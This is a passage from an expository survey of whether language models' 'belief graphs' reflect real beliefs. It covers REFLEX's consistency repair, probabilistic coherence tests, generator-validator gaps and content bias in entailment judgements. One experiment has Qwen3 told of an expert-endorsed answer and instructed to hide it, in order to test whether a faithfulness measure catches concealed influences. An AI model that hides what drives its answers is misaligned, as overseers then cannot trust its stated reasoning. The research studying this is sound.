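REFLEX turns Entailer's confidence c in a statement into a cost with the formula e^(9(c − 1)). For Entailer's rules, it uses 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)). The numbers 9, 36 and 1.02 come from tuning, and they make a large difference:

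| Entailer's confidence | Cost of flipping a statement | Cost of breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

When Entailer is equally confident in a statement and a rule, breaking the rule nearly always carries a smaller penalty than rejecting the statement. If every statement and rule in the melting-ice example had a confidence of 0.95, the solver would break the rule and keep the denial, provided it had only that rule to consider. With a smaller number in place of 36, it might have accepted the conclusion, even though Entailer's stated beliefs would be the same.

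REFLEX has nine such tuned settings. Seven scale the penalties, one sets the depth limit, and one removes exclusive-or constraints where Entailer's scores for a statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less. The last is meant to ignore cases where the model is unsure, but it also drops the constraint when the model gives 0.95 to both a statement and its negation, which is a clear contradiction. Maieutic prompting handles the same case more cautiously by not relying on the statement at all.

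Kassner and colleagues tuned the settings once, on the development questions of EntailmentBank, and kept them fixed for all their tests. This guards against tuning to each test set, but a penalty of 0.64 still doesn't measure how firmly the model holds a belief.

### What the repair achieved

To measure consistency, Kassner and colleagues look at all the rules whose premises are labelled true, and count how often the conclusion is labelled true as well:

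consistency = 1 − (rules with true premises and a false conclusion) / (rules with true premises)

If 100 rules have true premises and 13 of those have a false conclusion, consistency is 87%. Rules with a false premise do not count either way. The results compare Entailer's direct answers with those of REFLEX:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
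|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The largest difference in accuracy, on OpenBookQA, was five questions out of 500. On the EntailmentBank questions used for tuning, accuracy had risen from 78.6% to 81.8%, so most of that improvement did not carry over to new questions.

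The rise in consistency provides very little evidence about the language model. The solver minimizes the total penalty for broken rules, and the consistency score counts broken rules, so a large improvement mainly shows that the solver works. It could improve the score just as well if every rule were false, provided that it could find labels to satisfy them. REFLEX deletes any rule that is still broken from the final graph, so it could report 100% consistency. The scores of around 96% must therefore include the deleted rules.

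The "before" scores are more informative because they measure, without relying on a solver, how well the model's stated beliefs fit together. Entailer's labels broke between 12% and 14% of the applicable rules that Entailer itself had written and scored.

Kassner and colleagues also hid one kind of constraint from the solver at a time, then measured consistency on the complete graph. They used the tuning questions, where consistency was 87.5% before any repair:

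| Constraints given to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All | 96.1% |
| All except the multiple-choice constraint | 95.8% |
| All except the entailment rules | 93.8% |
| All except the exclusive-or constraints | 90.4% |

All three kinds of rule help, but by very different amounts. Without any entailment rules, the solver still achieved nearly three-quarters of the full gain. Making statements agree with their negations improved consistency more than the chains of reasons did, although a reader would take the chains to be the point of the graph.

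Accuracy probably improved much more in BeliefBank than in REFLEX because BeliefBank's constraints brought in outside information, as did the inference models in ConCoRD and the best version of maieutic prompting. In REFLEX, Entailer writes and judges both the statements and the rules. Reconciling those judgements can correct mistakes, but it cannot add facts that Entailer lacked. The comparison is loose because the systems used different models and questions. Maieutic prompting also gained about seven points over direct questioning when it used GPT-3's own links, so a model's judgements can sometimes correct one another. GPT-3 had started at 58%, only a little better than guessing, so there were more mistakes to correct.

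### Whose beliefs the repaired graph shows

REFLEX does not change the language model. Even after the solver has accepted that heating ice leaves a puddle, Entailer still outputs a denial when asked directly. The repaired graph therefore describes the combined system of Entailer and the solver. Kassner and colleagues suggest using the corrections to further train or edit the model, but leave this to future work.

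The repaired graph is worse evidence of what the model believes than the original graph, because each label the solver flips replaces an answer the model gave with its opposite. A reader who saw only the repaired graph would take the flipped labels for the model's opinion. The repaired graph may well be more useful, though, to someone who wants an answer with a supporting argument.

The repair doesn't support the route claim either, because the graph doesn't show how the language model reached the answer that the solver flipped.

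### Why some answers were still wrong

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong and found five main causes. They gave the approximate share of errors for each cause, and an error could have more than one cause.

In about 30% of cases, the graph lacked a rule it needed. One question asked which a human cannot survive losing: the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX chose the lung because the graph had no rule that a person with two lungs can live without one. In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief, like Entailer's belief that a river delta is a reservoir of fresh water, because either the model was too confident or the graph had too little evidence against the belief.

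Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. For example, Entailer generated the rule that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Many of these errors involve words like "some" and "all". Ambiguous wording also caused about 10%. On a question about which reservoir could always provide fresh water, REFLEX rejected the expected answer, mountain glaciers, because Entailer gave high confidence to the statement that glaciers will not always be there. Kassner and colleagues concede that this is arguably right.

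In the remaining 10%, more than one answer was valid. For example, a beach ball could be filled with oxygen or water, and REFLEX found sound reasons for both. The correct answer in the dataset was the better one, which is not always the option with the strongest proof.

A better solver would not fix the two most common problems, because a solver can only weigh the statements and rules it is given. Keeping a false belief adds no penalty if the belief conflicts with nothing else in the graph, so this method finds fewer of a model's mistakes when those mistakes are consistent with each other.

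### What the nodes and links mean in newer graphs

Kassner and colleagues expected their design to work with newer models, which could write and check premises from ordinary instructions, but had not tested this. Researchers have since used much stronger models to draw graphs of statements, often for other purposes. Graphs that look similar can represent very different things.

In some belief graphs, the nodes are competing answers. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) ask a model the same question several times and merge answers that entail each other. They draw a one-way link from a specific answer to a more general one that it entails, as from "1926" to "in the 1920s". The aim is to distinguish harmless variation from real uncertainty. Suppose that out of ten answers, four are "1926", three are "in the 1920s" and three are "in the early 20th century". An older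 measure would count these as three rival answers and give high uncertainty. In the graph, the first answer entails the other two, so the uncertainty is zero. If three of the answers had been "1929", the graph would have two incompatible specific answers, and the uncertainty would be higher.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the score could identify wrong answers from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For one of the smaller models, on questions people had typed into a search engine, the score reached 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the older measure and 0.5 for guessing. A separate inference model supplies the links, as in ConCoRD. None of the nodes is a reason for any other, so the graph does not show how the model reached an answer.

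Other graphs represent the state of an investigation. King and colleagues, whose method for scoring AI agents appeared in the previous section, link claims to evidence that supports or undermines them, and use a separate label for missing evidence. Missing evidence makes a claim uncertain without making it false, a distinction that REFLEX's true and false labels cannot express. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph of claims, partial answers and open questions, joined by links for support, dependence and contradiction. The proposal is mathematical, with a small worked example in two dimensions. When two claims contradict each other, it removes or weakens the one held with less confidence. That rule alone would have kept the spider in the giraffe and spider example. REFLEX chose the giraffe because its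 solver also weighed the rest of the graph.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debate questions that have no agreed answer. Each copy receives a philosophical outlook, such as empiricism, writes a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims that support a thesis, and declares which items depend on which. No item may be stronger than its weakest support. The strength of the thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), so three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.6, and nine give 0.72. Adding another equally strong claim therefore strengthens the thesis, whereas adding another premise to a proof in Entailer can only lower the proof's score.

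After each round, a judge, also played by o4-mini, decides which challenges succeed, and the debaters revise their graphs. In debates on free will, the empiricist did better when the judge scored only logic, and a believer in the supernatural did better when it scored only ethics. The instructions determine both the starting position and the standard for revising it, so these graphs show how a model argues for an assigned view and are poor evidence of what it would accept without the assignment.

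*Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) gives the model a list of propositions, instead of having it generate them, and tests whether it can mark which pairs are inconsistent. This isolates a skill that any self-checking belief graph depends on, since a model that misses contradictions between given sentences will also miss them between its own.

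### Graphs drawn from a model's reasoning

Many recent graphs are built from reasoning text that a model has already written. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a program extracts claims from a model's attempts at puzzles. A language model then goes through the claims in order, linking each one to earlier claims or recording it as stated without support. Because the puzzles run as software, another program can check whether each claim is true. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar graph with several kinds of link, including inference, background information and observation. It separates steps that advance a solution from those that only plan or check it.

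*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) uses GPT-5 to turn explanations by people and by language models into graphs, in order to compare how the two groups judge misused scientific studies. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-5's graphs, which is good evidence that the graphs capture what the explanations say. But the annotators could check the graphs only against the explanations, so their agreement isn't evidence that the graphs are accurate about the models themselves.

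In *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), a model produces candidate graphs from a prompt that contains the question, the correct answer, and an instruction to give three to five key steps leading to that answer. The graphs therefore cannot record how the model found the answer, though they may still be useful as training examples.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare their graph with the model's own behaviour. For each step in a piece of reasoning, a language model picks the smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows, given the question, and these become its links. Liu and colleagues then measure how well the model that wrote the reasoning can predict each step from the question alone, from the question and the linked steps, and from the question and all earlier steps. If all the earlier steps provide ten units of information about a step and the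 linked ones provide eight, 20% of the dependence lies outside the graph.

They report this share for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Outside the graph, whole response | Outside the graph, final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 5.5% |

The links captured most of the measurable dependence between steps, especially for the final answer. This supports a graph better than the REFLEX results do, because nobody compared REFLEX's links with the model's behaviour. The share of dependence outside the graph was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct, which fits the idea that a wrong answer can have an accurate explanation.

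The graph also contained many steps with no path to the answer. On MATH, these steps received about 36% of the total dependence. When Liu and colleagues deleted such steps and had models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

To check that their measure detects hidden influences, Liu and colleagues told Qwen3 that an expert endorsed a particular answer and instructed it not to mention this. The share of the final answer's dependence that fell outside the graph rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH-2. The rise was in the right direction, but the measure still placed about 95% of the dependence inside the graph when the model had been given the answer. One reason may be that the measure counts only dependence on earlier steps and takes the question as given throughout. If a model goes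 straight from the word "kiwi" to "cannot fly" without using its remarks about ratites, the measure cannot detect that direct route.

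## Evidence from repeated questioning: are the statements beliefs?

A belief graph counts every "yes" from the model as a belief. With people, we usually have more than one answer to go on. Someone who believes that kiwis cannot fly will say so however we word the question, and will answer no if we ask whether kiwis can fly. If a model's "yes" marks a belief in a similar sense, its answers should fit together in four ways:

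- It should give the same answer to a paraphrase.
- It should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. If it gives probabilities, the two should add up to 1.
- It should endorse the answers it generates when someone asks it to check them.
- Its probabilities should respect entailment. If A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give an example of a model breaking the last rule. In separate conversations, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how much of the Donbass region Russia would control at the end of October 2026. The model gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the region and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. The second outcome entails the first, so it cannot be more probable.

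If the model bet at these odds, a trader could be sure of a profit. The trader buys a contract from the model for 60 cents that pays $1 if Russia controls at least 70%, and sells the model a similar contract on 75% for 80 cents. Whenever the second contract pays out, the first does too, so the trader always gains at least 20 cents. Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A Dutch book exists exactly when a set of probabilities is *incoherent*, meaning that it breaks the laws of probability.

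Incoherence doesn't prove that a model lacks beliefs, since people are incoherent too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. But a belief graph requires more than such loose beliefs, because it puts one label on each sentence. If a small change of wording would change the label, the label partly reflects the wording as well as any belief.

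### Generating an answer and then checking it

Entailer's filter has premises to remove only because models sometimes write premises that they do not affirm when asked whether they are true.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models agreed with their own answers. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In some tasks, they asked the model for a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, then had it judge each, because a model that always said yes would get a perfect score if it judged only the answers it had given as correct. In others, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50%.

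| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| Changing one number to make an equation reach a target | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Writing in character when the task conflicts with the character | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| Average | 79.1% | 75.8% |

For our purposes, the average understates GPT-4's consistency. Trivia questions are the task most similar to the statements in a belief graph, and GPT-4 was consistent on them 95% of the time. Its lowest score came from tasks such as writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. If GPT-4 then failed to recognise the text as the advocate's, it may just have written text that didn't fit the role, which doesn't require conflicting beliefs about the world.

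The later paper *RankAlign* (2025) compares a model's generating and checking scores over many candidate answers, such as all the categories a poodle might belong to, rather than only the one answer the model generates. For a small Gemma model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76, so they were related but far from interchangeable.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap arises in training by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise these facts before they could produce them. The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked an open question, the models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to check each answer, they accepted both the new one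 and the old one.

If a model answers "yes" to two incompatible cures but only ever produces one of them, the other "yes" looks more like a sign that the sentence appeared in its training text than like a belief. The model accepts both because nothing in the new training text indicated that the old answer was wrong, and news about the real world rarely does so either.

Davidson and colleagues also found signs of this in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly American singles chart. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. This evidence is less convincing than the experiment with invented facts because the models might simply have mixed up neighbouring weeks.

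When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it would accept both a right and a wrong score for the same game in about 10% of cases (0.80 × 0.12). More reasoning did not close the gap between generating and checking answers. In OpenAI's models, more reasoning made "yes" more likely for both true and false statements.

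Old basketball scores are obscure, and the gap is smaller for facts that appear often in training text, so "A giraffe is a mammal" should be among the safest statements. The risk is greater for the specialised premises a model may write further down a chain of reasons, where people are also least able to spot a mistake.

### Statements and their negations

In REFLEX, constraints linking statements to their negations improved consistency more than the entailment rules did. Whether newer models still need this kind of correction depends a lot on the method used to elicit their answers.

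Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For a pair of sentences, the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction. They asked two models whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, with its reasoning mode turned off, and Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities instead of text. They got Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first word would be "yes" and by asking it to write them down.

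| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs under the first method, but in 2% under the second, where it more often accepted both. The two methods therefore seem unlikely to measure the same beliefs. Entailer essentially uses the first method to get its direct scores, so a graph built that way from Qwen would contain many contradictions that written probabilities would not produce.

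The word "not" accounted for only part of the incoherence. When the question instead asked whether one of the *other two* labels applied, which means the same thing without a negation, Qwen's first-word probabilities were even further below what coherence requires. The study used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing.

A good score on such a test isn't enough either. A system that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would be perfectly coherent, but its probabilities would contain no information about the sentences.

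OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better on opposites. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it questions that 553 people had answered before the 2020 American presidential election, such as how likely Biden was to win Ohio. They told GPT-5 to answer as if it did not know the result, and to take on the age, gender, education and home state of each person in turn. The sum of its probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.25 for the people.

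GPT-5 was less consistent about entailment. "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" entails "Biden wins Ohio", so the first can't be more probable than the second. Yet in 18.8% of its judgements about two events both happening, GPT-5 gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of the events. People made this error in 58.5% of their judgements.

The set-up may explain some of the contrast. GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. It could therefore get Trump's chances in Ohio by subtracting the number it had just given for Biden from 100%. For most of the questions about combinations, it no longer had access to some of the earlier answers that its new ones had to agree with.

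### Separate conversations

Graph builders usually ask the model about each statement separately, so that one answer can't influence another. Models are least consistent when questioned this way.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with 30 sets of forecasting questions. Ten sets contained a negation, ten a paraphrase, and ten a series of six rising thresholds like those for the Donbass. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the model broke the rule in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of a death toll that reached four figures. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of sets, and Gemma in one set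 out of 30.

They counted any difference as a violation, however small. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the errors. They showed 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each stock, each in a fresh session. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee for every dollar staked against the model's answers.

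The score also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. In one case, a model gave 0.400 to a small fall, 0.383 to a small rise, and 0.817 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.783, which is 0.033 too low. Raising each of them by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make the answers coherent, so the score is 0.011.

Scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

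Andrews and Sarkar then tried to make GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, do better or worse:

- Adding questions that linked two stocks, or two days, made its answers less coherent. A belief graph consists of linked statements, so this is a discouraging result for graph builders.
- Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Adding an irrelevant remark usually made things worse, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The worst remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased incoherence about tenfold.

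The model's answers were identical in all five repeats 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main reason its answers to different prompts disagreed. The model lacked a steady view of the stock that would make those answers agree.

Models do much better when the questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest that this is because models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that separate conversations share. That seems right, but it weakens the evidence from single conversations. A model that has just written "60%" can work out that the negation should get 40%, whatever it would have answered if asked about the negation first. The model may be producing this kind of consistency only as it answers.

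In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested models with irrelevant context by putting a neutral sentence before each question. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, for 16 models on six benchmarks, and tested another ten models on one of them.

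Answers that stayed the same were more often correct. On short factual questions, stability separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5. But asking the identical question many times scored 0.79, so the added sentences helped only a little. On high school statistics questions, stability was barely informative, at 0.60. Newer models gave more stable answers to those questions, which is some evidence of progress, though stable answers can still be wrong.

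*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a belief as structured only if the model also gets neighbouring facts right. For example, someone who really knows that kiwis are ratites should also know other facts about kiwis. This standard is closer to what a belief graph is supposed to capture.

### One number behind sixteen answers

These tests look for contradictions, but it's unclear how many contradictions are compatible with having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder, whose study was cited earlier in support of the word "belief", instead ask how much of a model's behaviour a single degree of belief can predict.

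In the medical setting, a model reads details such as a patient's age and blood pressure history, then gives 16 outputs about whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Three are direct estimates, given as a probability, a choice from five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One is a decision about whether to screen the patient. The other 12 are decisions with explicit stakes. In each, the model is told to screen if the probability is above a given threshold, told how much worse a missed case is than a needless test, or offered a bet that the patient has the disease.

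Smolin and Wilder matched the stakes across the three forms. A threshold of 33.3% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, and to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one. The other thresholds were 20%, 10% and 5%.

Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance of disease. It should screen at the 5%, 10% and 20% thresholds but not at 33.3%, and it should accept the bets matching the first three thresholds and decline the one matching the last. Someone who saw only the bets could work out that the model's degree of belief was between 20% and 33.3%, and predict its screening decisions.

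Real answers are noisier, so they fitted a statistical model. It assumes that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and that the probability report is scattered around z. For each decision, the chance of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve:

logit(chance of "yes") = a + b × logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and b is positive

Each decision has its own values of a and b, which determine how high z has to be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no" and how sharp the switch is. Because b is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, the exercise would be uninformative, because a single number with enough digits could encode any 16 answers.

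They estimated the curves from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the decisions to predict the estimates, and from the estimates to predict the decisions. They did this for nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the correct order, as mentioned earlier. This percentage is called *concordance*. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' outputs.

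Further checks support this result. Neither a second hidden number for each case nor more flexible curves improved the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a form of decision, or a whole subject, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the curves. For example, a rule estimated from kidney patients and social science experiments could predict votes in Werewolf.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. In the strongest models, this difference had largely disappeared. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. This supports labeling the statements in a graph with a probability that the model gives after reasoning, but not with the immediate "true" or "false" that Entailer used.

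Models can be this predictable and still give 60% and 80% in the wrong order because the two kinds of test measure different things. Concordance mostly depends on telling likely cases from unlikely ones, so errors of ten or twenty points do little harm when the cases range from 5% to 95%. Coherence tests compare answers that should be equal or nearly equal, so errors of that size decide the result. Strong models seem to have beliefs that are real enough to predict what they will do, but imprecise.

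This result has limited implications for belief graphs. All 16 prompts contained the same description of the patient, so a model could weigh the risk factors from scratch each time and still produce outputs that one number would predict, without storing that number or using it to decide. That would count as belief on Dennett's view, but not as an internal belief, which researchers look for by training truth probes on a network's activations.

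More importantly, each case involved only one uncertain event, so the experiment could not have revealed beliefs that don't fit together. The model that denied the puddle could have had a well-behaved degree of belief in each of its three statements about ice.

### Who or what has the belief

A language model may produce different reasoning each time it answers the same question. Smolin and Wilder tested whether its beliefs change with the reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per subject. The passages did not have to end in a number. They then sampled five probability estimates from each passage.

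Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for a single case came from which passage it had written beforehand. In a related test, decisions made after one passage helped to predict estimates made after another, but decisions made after the same passage as the estimates usually predicted them better.

Some of the beliefs we attribute to a model belong to the model itself, because they persist across conversations, and others belong to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder mention a third candidate, the model while it plays a particular persona. They don't try to settle which of these is the real believer, and for a belief graph the answer may depend on the graph's purpose. A graph used to predict what a model will tell its next thousand users should include the beliefs that persist, while one used to explain why the model gave a patient bad advice should include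 the beliefs it had in that conversation.

A model's beliefs may not stay stable even within one conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes or no to questions about it. The paper distinguishes a model that contradicts its earlier answers from one whose answers remain consistent while its chosen object changes. For example, a player who has answered yes to "is it an animal?" and "does it live in water?" can switch from a shark to a dolphin without anyone noticing. The recorded answers would still look like the beliefs of someone with one object in mind.

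This complicates the repair of a graph like REFLEX's, which comes from hundreds of separate calls to one model. If someone built such a graph with a current model that reasons before it answers, the model would reason separately about each statement, and many of the contradictions might be between statements from different conversations. The solver would then be reconciling several slightly different sets of beliefs. Asking for the whole graph in a single conversation would probably make the statements agree much better, but partly because the model's earlier statements would be in its context.

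### What has improved and what has not

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones, and newer evidence mostly supports this. Strong models rarely give contradictory answers about a statement and its opposite when they can see their earlier answers. Rewording a decision as a bet no longer changes their choice much. For common facts, I expect a strong model that answers "yes" to keep doing so under almost any rewording, but the recent tests mostly used forecasts and obscure facts, where errors are more likely.

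Models still give incompatible probabilities to related questions in separate conversations, and an irrelevant remark can change their answers. They sometimes accept an outdated or false answer alongside the right one, and more reasoning does not reliably prevent this. The label on a statement can also depend on whether one reads the model's first word or asks it to write a probability. A single "yes" is therefore decent evidence of belief when the fact is well known. For an obscure premise deep in a chain, one has to try several wordings, the negation and an open question to find out whether the model has a settled view.

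## Evidence from entailment tests: do the premises support the answer?

Even if a model accepts every premise in a chain, however the question is worded, the chain supports the answer only if the answer also follows from those premises. Researchers use two standards to decide whether it does.

Under *strict deduction*, a conclusion follows if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Under *textual entailment*, the usual standard for belief graphs, it follows if a person would reasonably infer it. One step in BaRDa, the test set by Clark and colleagues, infers that a magnet can pick up paperclips from the premises that a magnet can pick up steel objects and that a paperclip is made of steel. Almost anyone would accept this, but it fails as a deduction because the first premise does not mean that every magnet can pick up every steel object. Adding "every" to the premise would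 make the step valid, but the premise would then be false, since a fridge magnet can't lift a steel girder.

### Rules with exceptions

Many premises in belief graphs are *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that describe what is normal for a kind of thing. People accept "birds fly" even though they know penguins don't. It leads to a true conclusion when combined with "a robin is a bird", but with "a kiwi is a bird" the conclusion is false, even though people would accept both of its premises. Entailer's claim that seeds are found inside strawberries is wrong for the same reason.

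A new premise can undo an inference from a generic such as "birds fly", though it can never undo a strict deduction. Someone who knows only that a kiwi is a bird should expect it to fly until they learn that it is a ratite. This is a problem for belief graphs because the model scores each rule on its own. Suppose a model accepts that birds fly and that a kiwi is a bird, and also accepts the rule that these statements entail that kiwis fly, but denies that kiwis fly. By REFLEX's measure the model is inconsistent, even though its labels for all three statements are reasonable. The sensible repair is to drop the rule, and if the solver changes a label instead, it introduces a mistake.

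*DERELAB* (2026) tests how well models handle defaults and exceptions, including whether they revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. In one condition, GPT-5-mini recognised that the evidence weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20.3% of the time. A bias towards the earlier conclusion was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, including those with GPT-5.1. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

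### When the model already accepts the conclusion

In Entailer and REFLEX, the same model generates the premises and scores both the answer and the link from the premises to the answer. The main danger is that the model will rate the link as valid because it already rates the answer as true. The link then adds no support, because its score counts the model's rating of the answer a second time.

A model may also reject a step because it rejects the conclusion, which is worse for finding contradictions. REFLEX could detect the conflict about melting ice only because Entailer accepted the rule but rejected the conclusion that there would be a puddle. If Entailer had rejected the rule too, the conflict would not have appeared in the graph, so a model with more of this bias can look more consistent.

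McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this bias in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They started with pairs of short sentences, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Then they swapped the premise's verb phrase for a random one, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". A random premise rarely entails the conclusion, so the right answer was nearly always no. (In a manual check, 9.6% of the new premises did entail it by accident.)

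They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. If a model considered the conclusion true, it was about twice as likely to answer wrongly that the random premise entailed it (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

Changing the names in a sentence also had a large effect. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. But when McKenna and colleagues substituted random names that often appear in the news, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. The models seem to have relied partly on memorised facts about the original names.

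The bias can make a model look much better at judging entailment than it is. By the everyday standard, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". A model that checks only whether the conclusion is true gets this case right but gets the reverse wrong, because Google did buy YouTube, but owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the bias favored the right verdict and 10.8 when it favored the wrong one. Telling the models to ignore outside knowledge made little difference.

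*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared five language models with people, who are known to have a similar bias. For example, the argument "all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays" is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, but it sounds fine. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form but makes people much less likely to call the argument valid.

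In the new experiments, people and all five models judged such arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The most common error was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and rejecting a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion was less common. Giving the models a few worked examples improved their accuracy slightly but did not remove the bias.

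Lampinen and colleagues detected no effect of believability on accuracy in an easier task, which was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical answer is that seas are smaller than puddles. People and models were both fairly accurate on it. The bias may therefore have little effect on judgments of easy links, such as the one from mammals to giraffes. It matters more for links that are hard to judge, where it is most important that the verdict not depend on the answer.

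### How much of the bias remains

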